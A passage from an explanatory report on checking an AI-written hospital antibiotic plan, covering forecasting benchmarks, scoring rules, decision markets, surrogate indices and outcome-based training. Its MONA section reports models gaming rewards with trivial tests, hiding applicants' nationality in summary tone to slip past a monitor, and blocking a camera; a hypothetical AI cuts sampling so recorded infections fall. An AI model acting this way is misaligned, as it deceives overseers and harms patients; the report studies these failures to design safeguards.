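| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When a score really rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Any honest forecaster with incomplete information will do the same, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do exceptionally well. The committee sees the forecast and not the result, so it needs to know how much the actual change varies with the forecast. The slope of that relationship is R² divided by the slope of the fitted line, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5. A reader should therefore shrink these forecasts a little rather than inflate them.

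Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, and nothing in a single forecast shows whether it is for a task the model predicts well. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed constraining a dog-breed classifier ten times more strongly, intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Each of these experiments ran for at most 15 minutes and changed one thing in a working program, while the rotation plan would change every ward for years.

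### Models and skilled human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, though the margin could be due to chance.

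The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute lists it as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

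The Metaculus tournament is better evidence on this point because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. The bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. But four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

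A panel that mixes generalist forecasters with medical specialists seems reasonable for the hospital. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, from a tournament about dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Medical specialists could also supply facts that a generalist would not know to look for.

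The committee most needs answers to conditional questions, which none of these results covers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

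### What would happen if, and what would happen because

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. It may be right only because an already bad economy helps them win, in which case it is not evidence of the effect of their policies.

The hospital could make the same mistake if the committee is likely to adopt the schedule only during a surge of resistant infections. Suppose that in a surge year the chance of a high infection count is 80% under current practice and 60% under the schedule, while in a calm year the chances are 20% and 10%. The schedule helps in both kinds of year. But a forecaster who expects the committee to adopt the schedule in a surge year but not in a calm one should give a 60% chance of a high count with adoption and 20% without it. A reader who took the difference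 between those forecasts as the schedule's effect would wrongly reject the schedule.

One remedy is to make the condition more specific, with separate forecasts for a surge year and a calm year. Alexander notes that a model can work through far more combinations of conditions than a person would, though nobody has measured how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A hospital can't rerun a year, but it could randomly choose which wards start the schedule, so that a surge would be no more likely on those wards than on the others.

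### When the forecasts choose the plan

Another problem appears if the committee acts on the forecasts. The simplest policy is to adopt whichever option has the highest forecast chance of success, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls the MAX rule. Forecasts for the rejected options can then never be checked against outcomes, so forecasters face no penalty for getting them wrong.

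Imagine a committee that scores its only forecaster with the Brier rule. She believes resistant infections have a 60% chance of falling by a tenth under the schedule, and a 10% chance under current practice. If she reports both honestly, the committee adopts the schedule and her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she instead gives the schedule a 5% chance and still reports 10% for current practice, the committee keeps current practice and her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She lowers her expected penalty by blocking the plan she thinks is better, because the failure of current practice is easier to predict. The Brier rule is proper, so it rewards an honest forecast about whichever option the committee chooses, but it also gives her a reason to influence that choice.

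Other scoring rules share the Brier rule's fault. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) lets a decision maker reliably identify and take the best action in this way. Developers who trained a model on scores from adopted plans could teach it the same behaviour without intending to.

Decision markets, in which traders bet on the results of each option and the prices guide the choice, have the same weakness. When an organisation rejects an option, it voids the bets on it and nobody gains or loses money. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders therefore lose nothing by manipulating the price of an option that is then rejected. A ward manager who disliked the schedule could push its price down by betting against it, and if the committee rejected the schedule as a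 result, he would get his money back.

### Giving every plan some chance

The standard remedy is to decide partly by lot. The committee gives each option k a probability φₖ of adoption, which can be high for the option with the best forecast but must never be zero. It then divides the forecaster's penalty Sₖ for the chosen option by φₖ. Her expected total is

Σ φₖ × (Sₖ/φₖ) = Σ Sₖ,

so the adoption probabilities cancel and she can't gain by influencing them.

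If the committee adopts the option with the better forecast nine times out of ten, the honest forecaster in the example expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Claiming 5% for the schedule would raise its expected penalty to (0.05 − 0.60)² + 0.24, or about 0.54, and the total to 0.63. Lying no longer benefits her, because the committee might still adopt the schedule and her forecast would then be scored against the result.

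The drawback, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) states, is that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse. That may be acceptable when choosing between two harmless drugs. But if the pooled forecast gives a plan a 30% chance of destroying the last-line drug, a one-in-ten chance of adopting the plan adds three percentage points to the hospital's risk of losing that drug. No committee should accept that added risk for the sake of honest forecasts.

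Reducing the lottery to one chance in a thousand lowers the added risk to 0.03 percentage points, but the rule then multiplies the penalty by 1,000 if the plan is drawn. A hospital can't fine a doctor on that scale, and a forecaster might never see a rejected plan adopted in her career.

The committee could exclude dangerous plans before the draw. But if it relies on forecasts of harm to do this, those forecasts never resolve, and an expert who exaggerates a danger to block a plan will never be found out. The record would include forecasts of safety, which resolve after a plan is adopted, but leave out most forecasts of danger. Over the years, this could make cautious forecasters look less accurate than they are, because they would get no credit for the disasters they helped prevent.

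Other remedies avoid adopting the whole plan at random. The hospital could randomly decide whether to try a small, reversible version, such as one ward for one month, though that would reveal little about harms that take years to spread. It could also ask for forecasts of a related fact that can be checked whatever the committee decides. For instance, the experts could forecast how many stored samples carry the gene that confers resistance to two of the scheduled drugs, and the laboratory could test the samples before the committee meets. This gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the gene, but the committee still has to infer what the gene means for the plan.

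*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) also lists zero-sum joint scores, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Steering the committee towards a predictable option then gives a forecaster no advantage, because it makes the task easier for both. Reciprocal scoring works similarly, because forecasts are scored against another group's forecast whether or not the network adopts the plan. For a plan that might be dangerous, it is probably best to keep the decision with people who earn nothing from the scores, and to use several forecasters so that none can decide the outcome alone.

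### Harms that nobody asked about

A forecast covers only the question someone thought to ask. If the critic in the debate had not raised *C. difficile*, the committee would have had no reason to ask about it, and perfect answers to the other three questions would not have revealed the danger. This limitation matters more for a plan that nobody anticipated, because people write questions about the kinds of failure they already know about.

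Track records also come from familiar kinds of events, most of which resolve within months. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that good short-term forecasters may acquire habits that fail over longer periods, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Forecasts of AI progress since then fit that worry. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. A single 5% event proves little, but this forecast was one of many that erred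 in the same direction.

Forecasting skill may not carry over even between parts of one subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of AI predictions, and finds that the technical forecasts mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Likewise, a doctor with an excellent record of predicting next month's infection counts could be poor at predicting how resistance spreads over ten years.

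A broader question can cover some of what the committee has missed. One example is "If the network adopts the schedule on 1 March 2027, will it stop the schedule for any safety reason before 1 March 2029?" Forecasters can answer without imagining the reason by starting from how often similar plans have been stopped. If the network stopped 6 of its last 50 major treatment changes on safety grounds, 12% is a sensible starting point. If the experts think the harms already on the list have a combined 5% chance of stopping the schedule, the remaining 7 percentage points are a rough allowance for harms that nobody has named.

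This question resolves "yes" only if somebody notices the harm and acts on it. Resistance could build up in nursing homes without anyone stopping the schedule, and managers who had staked their reputations on the plan might explain away early warnings. The committee could add a second broad question that does not depend on the managers, such as whether an outside reviewer with access to nursing-home records will find any serious harm from the schedule. The wards could not learn from either question what to watch for.

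Chandak and colleagues' format goes a step further by asking the forecaster to supply the answer as well as its probability. The committee could ask for the most likely reason that the schedule would stop. In their scoring rule, where higher is better, a forecaster who names a reason with probability q gets 1 − (1 − q)² if she is right and −q² if she is wrong. If her true belief in that reason is p, her expected score is

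p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²,

which is highest when q = p and then equals p². She therefore does best by naming the reason she thinks most likely and reporting her real confidence in it.

That incentive works against the committee when it is looking for rare disasters. Naming a familiar problem with a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.01, while naming a catastrophe with a 1% chance has one of 0.0001. Experts who want a good score will all name the familiar problem. The committee would learn more by asking each expert for a serious harm not yet on the list, and paying them for the search instead of for accuracy.

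The 12% also comes from plans that doctors wrote. An AI system's plan may fail in ways that none of those 50 did. The network has little experience with such plans, so it has more reason to raise the 12% than to lower it.

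## Waiting for the outcome and scoring it

If the network starts the schedule on 1 March 2027, the forecasts about it will begin to resolve within months. To be able to compare the experts' forecasts with what happened, the committee should store the plan as the AI system wrote it, the version of the system, and each expert's forecasts and reasons before the schedule starts. Otherwise, experts may later remember being more doubtful than they were.

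The hospital should also decide in advance which measures count, because it tracks so many that some will improve by luck. If 20 unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of looking significantly better when nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The plan's supporters could then cite that improvement as evidence that the plan worked.

The experts had forecast whether resistant infections would fall by at least 10% in the first year and whether more than 50 patients would test positive for *C. difficile* in May and June. Suppose infections fall by 12% and 31 patients test positive. The answer to the first question is then yes, and the answer to the second is no.

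| Expert | Forecast: infections fall | Brier penalty | Forecast: over 50 patients | Brier penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.085 |
| Pharmacist | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| Nursing-home doctor | 30% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.265 |

The last step is to use the scores to adjust how much weight each expert gets next time, which here means giving the specialist more. But the question about the last-line drug, to which the specialist gave 1% and the doctor 20%, won't be resolved until 2030. Benefits often appear before slow harms do, so a committee that keeps one running score per expert will give the optimists more influence before anyone knows whether the pessimists were right. The committee would do better to keep a separate score for questions about harm.

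### Training a model on outcomes

Developers can feed the scores back to a model instead of to a committee. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoided the wait by using events that had already happened. For each of 5,120 training questions, the model received only news published before a cutoff date. A second model, the resolver, determined what had happened from later news, without access to any forecasts.

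The model in training, Qwen3-32B, made four attempts at each question. Each attempt was a chain of reasoning that ended in a probability. The reward was the logarithmic score, with its sign set so that higher was better. Training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the four and weakened the others.

Suppose the four attempts give 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the true chance is 60%. The table shows how far each reward would be above or below the average of the four rewards.

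| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.55 | +0.54 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.43 | −0.72 | −0.03 |

On any single question, training most reinforces an extreme forecast that matches the outcome. Accurate forecasts score best only on average over many questions, so the method needs thousands of them.

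Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus and 500 they generated from later news. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
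| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model, not trained this way | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The gain is large, but the untrained model was hardly better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning how confident to be, rather than learning more about the world. Turtel and colleagues also kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the model could not have learned to forecast disasters with a probability below 0.1%.

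In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that waits for real outcomes before it updates the model. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model must search the web before it answers. The system stores the whole trajectory (the question, the searches, what they returned and the forecast). At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored trajectories and updates the model. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

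Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this, and they improved in most subject areas. However, the models could read prediction-market prices, so they may partly have learned to find and copy other people's forecasts. They couldn't do that for an untried hospital plan, because nobody runs a prediction market on one.

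On average, the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes at the scheduled time. Some of those events had been postponed or cancelled, so the missing outcomes were probably not a random sample, and discarding them could skew the results. Similarly, a hospital that dropped every plan with late results might well be dropping the plans that ran into trouble.

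### Learning before the outcome arrives

A forecaster can learn from an outcome that a forecast was wrong, but not which record they should have read. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to get that information before the outcome is known. Their agent, Milkyway, forecasts the same open question several times as new evidence appears. After each attempt it writes a note in a fixed format, and an editing step compares the notes to find what the earlier attempts missed. The agent may not carry forward an answer, only short advice about which factors to follow, where to look for evidence and when to stay unsure.

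One question asked for a figure on migration into China's Hebei province, and the answer was 4.48. The agent first predicted 35.20 because it had read a different statistic. Its notes led it to distrust that source and look for the right one, and its last three forecasts were between 5.2 and 5.5. Versions without this kind of advice ended at about 27.

With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, scores on two batches of questions rose by 14.0 and 16.9 points between four days and one day before resolution. They rose by 6.0 and 7.8 points with free-form memory, and by 0.9 and 7.8 with no memory. The batches had only 35 and 28 questions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

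The committee could ask for new forecasts every month. If the specialist's estimate of the risk to the last-line drug jumps when he sees the nursing-home results for June, the committee learns that he should have asked for those records in February. The new estimate may still be wrong, since forecasters can also overreact to news.

### Early measurements in place of slow outcomes

A committee that can't wait until 2030 can use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the final outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way. A surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, applied one to a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years,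 with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

To build an index for the schedule, the hospital would first learn from past records how the early measurement relates to the late outcome. In this invented example, the early measurement is the share of a ward's patients who carry the shared resistance gene after three months, and the late outcome is whether bacteria resistant to the last-line drug appear on the ward within three years. The hospital would then run a trial, take only the early measurement, and use that relationship to estimate how likely the late outcome is.

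| Patients carrying the gene | Chance of the late outcome, from past records | Share of wards on the schedule | Share of wards on current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 1–5% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Over 5% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

For wards on the schedule, the index is 0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 14.4%. For the other wards it is 7.2%, so the schedule seems to double the risk.

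*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such a calculation. Nothing hidden may influence both which wards get the schedule and how they fare, which random assignment takes care of. The relationship in the past records must still hold in the trial. The central assumption, called surrogacy, is that

P(Y given S, X and A) = P(Y given S and X),

where Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements, X the wards' characteristics and A whether they used the schedule. In other words, the treatment may affect the late outcome only through what the early measurements capture. If the schedule also spreads a second gene that nobody tests for, the index will miss the damage.

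The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of this failure. It compared the drugs encainide and flecainide with a placebo in heart attack survivors, and patients on the drugs died more than twice as often. Doctors had reasonably expected the drugs to save lives, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats and patients with many of those beats after a heart attack were more likely to die. But the drugs could also trigger fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the count of suppressed beats did not capture.

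A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden factor affects both it and the long-term outcome. For example, people with more free time use an online service more this week and are more likely to still use it next year, so past data exaggerate how much a change that raises this week's use will improve long-term retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a change could even lower retention, a situation called the surrogate paradox.

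Reversals like this seem to be uncommon in ordinary commercial experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of data from 200 Netflix experiments to predict effects at 63 days. The statistical conclusions from the predictions matched those from the 63-day data about 95% of the time. But the index missed between a fifth and about a third of the changes that the 63-day data justified launching.

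Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Most thought reversals were rare, though they had little systematic evidence. They did know of some, such as when Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and the group was more active after one month but less active after two years.

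Sigerson and colleagues also found general agreement that a surrogate works only for changes similar to those it was derived from. For example, a team might notice that people who return after seven days tend to stay, and then send everyone a notification every seven days, which brings people back without making them more likely to stay. Platforms also stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. Both problems are worse for a plan unlike anything a hospital has tried.

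### Publications and citations as a measure of quality

Research proposals can be scored on surrogate outcomes, such as whether somebody later publishes the idea, in which journal, and how many people cite it. *Proof of Time* scores models' judgements of ideas against later citations, awards and changes in what researchers work on. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) scores generated ideas against later papers on 52 topics.

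*IdeaTaste* does this on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using only literature from before 2026. A model then compared each proposal with similar papers from 2026 on five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gave more credit for rarer kinds of agreement. For comparison, the researchers also measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on cited literature. They often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely took the same approaches.

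A low score could mean that a proposal is bad or that nobody else has thought of it. Funding, fashion and the methods researchers already know also affect what a community publishes. A good idea that no researcher anticipated will match none of next year's papers, so a judge trained to predict matches would learn to reject such ideas.

The results show only a loose link between matching and quality. When the models chose their own topics in machine-learning systems, Llama 4 Scout scored 4.3% for matching ideas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.9%. But in the blinded expert review, Llama's proposals scored 22.5 out of 100 overall and DeepSeek's scored 46.9, close to the 49.5 for published papers.

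The researchers also tested whether AI proposals with no human counterpart were overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave these proposals 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for AI proposals that had a counterpart. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker, which is probably true on average but is little help in judging any one proposal. The two groups' overall ratings hardly differed (37.9 and 39.2). The reviewers belong to the community whose taste is in question, and expected success is the kind of guess that proved unreliable in the ideation–execution study. The reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding was weak.

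Citations have similar problems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines a paper's impact as the expected number of citations it will ever receive, and a model's judgement as how often it picks the higher-impact paper from a pair. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) objects that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections.

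Gong and colleagues used journal decisions instead. They reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches, with the methods and results removed, and trained models to predict which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best trained model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members on the pitches without a tied vote, and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading models.

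These models learned only where journals place articles, although experts and general-purpose models can't easily report this. In the formula R = q + b + e, combining thousands of editorial decisions averages out the random error e but keeps the shared error b. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journals may favour incremental work and dominant paradigms, and that their models may inherit this bias. Every pitch came from a published article, so the data left out ideas that no journal accepted.

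### How many outcomes it takes

Even a perfect measure reveals little when there are few outcomes. Suppose one AI system's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of declaring one when there is none, a hospital needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

plans from each. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 384, and a slightly more careful formula gives 388.

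| Rates to tell apart | Plans needed from each source (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% success | 90 |
| 60% and 50% success | 390 |
| 55% and 50% success | 1,560 |
| 2% and 1% serious harm | 2,300 |

A network that adopted four major plans a year from each system would need almost a century to collect 390 from each. After 50 plans from each, the worse system would still have the better record about 13% of the time. Hospitals could pool their records. They could also compare numbers of infections, because counting each plan only as a success or a failure discards information. A laboratory that tests thousands of short computer programs doesn't have this difficulty. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

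A single outcome is even weaker evidence. Before the trial, the committee might have thought the specialist's 1% and the doctor's 20% were equally likely to be the right estimate of the last-line drug's risk. If the resistant bacteria don't appear by 2030, the odds shift towards the specialist by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24, which raises his chance of being right from 50% to 55%. If they do appear, the odds shift towards the doctor by a factor of 20. The first result is more likely but much less informative, and the committee will be tempted to treat it as proof that the doctor worried too much.

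### When only adopted plans get a score

Turtel and colleagues could score every forecast because the outcomes became known regardless of what the model predicted. A record of how plans turned out is distorted because it covers only the plans that somebody adopted.

Suppose half of an AI system's plans are good, and a committee approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the committee approves 40 good and 10 bad, so the adopted plans have an 80% success rate. That rate depends on both the system's plans and the committee's review. A manager who attributed it to the system alone might abolish the review, and the success rate would fall to 50%.

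Choosing plans by their forecasts also makes forecasters look overconfident. If two plans each have a 60% chance of success and the forecasts are 50% and 70%, the committee adopts the second. The forecasts were right on average, but only the one that was too high can be scored. Adopting plans at random would remove this bias.

Conditions can also change before the outcome is scored. A mild winter could reduce infections on every ward, which is another reason to start the schedule on only some of them. The plan may change too. Sigerson and colleagues note that long experiments often end up testing a series of revisions instead of the original idea. If the pharmacy swaps two drugs in the third month, the final result is no longer a good test of the plan the AI system wrote.

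Standards also change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015–2020, and it was 46.7% accurate on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The version trained on older articles labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional" because top journals had become harder to get into. By 2030 the hospital will probably have replaced the AI system that wrote the schedule, so the last score will apply to a system that is no longer in use.

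### Harms that must not happen even once

Learning from an outcome requires letting it happen. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a type of plan destroys the last-line drug less than 1% of the time, the hospital would need to carry out about 300 such plans in a row without a disaster. If the true risk were 1%, the hospital would have a 95% chance of losing the drug over the course of 300 plans.

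Rewarding outcomes is also dangerous because it reinforces whatever produced the result, including methods that no overseer considered. Suppose developers train an AI system to reduce recorded infections. In January it recommends taking fewer samples to save money, and in March it proposes a new schedule. Each step looks harmless. Recorded infections then fall because the laboratory is testing less, and training reinforces both steps.

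Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such multi-step tricks. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the reward for that action plus all the rewards expected later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts each action to raise only

r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the second term is the overseer's estimate, made before anyone sees the results, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. In the hospital example, the advice to take fewer samples would have to earn approval on its own merits in January, and the fall in recorded infections later in the year would not count towards it.

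The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three experiments. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, so it earned high rewards for bad programs. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards, but its programs did better on a separate set of proper tests.

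In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the score. After ordinary training, the model encoded the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality. In the third experiment, a simple grid game, the agent learned through ordinary training to block a camera so that it could score twice.

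The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the hidden signals came back. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score and the overseer would then reward the trick. A hospital that approved steps based on forecasts of recorded infections would have approved the cut in sampling. It needs to ask its experts whether a step is a good idea as well as whether it will improve the figure.

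MONA excludes strategies that overseers can't understand in advance, including good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move beforehand would probably not have rewarded it. Similarly, an AI system trained with MONA might never propose an excellent rotation schedule if the schedule's advantage was too subtle for the committee to see.

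MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as a persuasive but false argument in a single proposal. The approval is only as good as the overseer's judgment, so MONA shares every weakness of expert ratings. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage. They suggested it for later systems, or for properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

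A hospital can still learn from outcomes without using them to reward the AI system that writes its plans. It could use them to score its forecasters and improve its list of conditions, and train the system only on what the committee approves beforehand. Some danger would remain, because experts whose standing depends on recorded infections will gradually learn to approve whatever lowers the recorded count. The committee could reduce that risk by having an outside laboratory measure infections under a sampling policy that neither the experts nor the AI system can change.

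## Combining the checks and deciding whether to act

The committee has to decide years before outcomes can settle whether the rotation plan is safe. It therefore has to rely on the other methods, each of which misses something.

| Method | What it needs | Time | Mistakes it catches | Mistakes it misses | Information about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Experts or models, and a rubric | Minutes to hours | Visible weaknesses in the proposal | Errors the raters share, and results nobody can predict | None, unless the rubric asks for it |
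| Necessary conditions | A list written in advance, and records | Hours to weeks | Broken rules, invented sources, mismatched numbers | Faults not on the list | Good for harms that someone has named |
| Consistency checks | Related questions with a known rule | Minutes to hours | Answers that can't all be right | Coherent answers built on a false premise | Exposes contradictory risk estimates, but not ones that are all too low |
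| Peer prediction | Several judges with different information | Hours to days | Careless or insincere reports | Errors that all the judges share | Can bring out a minority's worry |
| Debate | Two capable models, and a judge who can check facts | Minutes, plus time to check records | A specific flaw that one side can point to | Flaws neither side finds, and the judge's predictable errors | Good for finding a harm, poor for estimating its size |
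| Forecasting | Forecasters with track records, and precise questions | Days to make, months or years to score | Vague optimism | Harms nobody asked about | A probability, seldom tested on rare disasters |
| Outcome scoring | An adopted plan and a fixed measure | Months to years | Forecasts and ratings that turned out wrong | Harms outside the measure, and the fate of rejected plans | Direct, but too late if the harm is permanent |

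If a plan must pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't change which plans get through. The committee can therefore run the quick checks first, since it won't need to hold a debate if it finds a contradiction in ten minutes.

### Three checks and a threshold

Suppose the AI system revises the rotation plan after the debate about gut infections, and the committee initially puts the chance that the new version would do serious harm at 10%. It runs three checks for harm: the list of conditions, a new debate, and a panel of forecasters who pass the plan if they estimate that the added risk is below an agreed limit. A harmful plan passes each check 30% of the time, and a safe plan passes 90% of the time.

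Out of 1,000 such plans, 100 would be harmful and 900 safe. If the checks make mistakes independently, an average of 2.7 harmful plans (100 × 0.3³) and 656 safe ones (900 × 0.9³) pass all three, so a plan that passes has a 0.4% chance of being harmful. If the checks always agree, the second and third add nothing, so 30 harmful plans and 810 safe ones pass, and the chance of harm is 3.6%.

Whether either figure is low enough depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from a safe plan, L the loss from a harmful one and p the chance of harm. Adopting the plan is better than rejecting it when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means

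p < G/(G + L).

If the harm is 100 times as large as the gain, the limit is 1/101, or just under 1%. The committee should adopt the plan if the checks are independent and reject it if they always agree, although it sees the same three passes in both cases.

The limit is lower for a plan that may not work. The hospital's experts gave the original schedule a 50% chance of cutting resistant infections by a tenth. At those odds, the limit falls to about 0.5%, and the plan qualifies only narrowly even with independent checks. A likely benefit can justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate of that risk.

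Checks can also disagree. If the checks are independent, each pass divides the odds of harm by 3 and each failure multiplies them by 7. A committee using a majority vote would adopt a plan that passed two checks and failed one, even though those results only lower its chance of being harmful from 10% to 8%.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) points out a weakness of averaging scores: if a program averages seven diagnostics, a system optimising against it only has to improve one number. How a score is used can also matter more than the score itself. In that paper's experiments, using one judge's scores did 10 percentage points worse than a majority vote under one rule, and 6.7 points better under another rule that limited when the judge could overrule a default answer.

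### How much correlation is too much

Real checks are partly correlated. As a simple model, suppose that all three checks give the same verdict with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two checks is then ρ.

| Correlation between checks | Chance of harm after three passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.0% |
| 0.28 | 1.5% |
| 0.39 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.6% |

A correlation of 0.15 is enough to reach the limit. Gorbett and Kohli measured average error correlations of 0.28 and 0.39 between language models, so three models with correlations that high could not clear this plan. Errors in a list of conditions, a debate and a forecast may be less correlated than errors from three models answering the same question, but not if one model drafts the list, argues in the debate and makes the forecasts.

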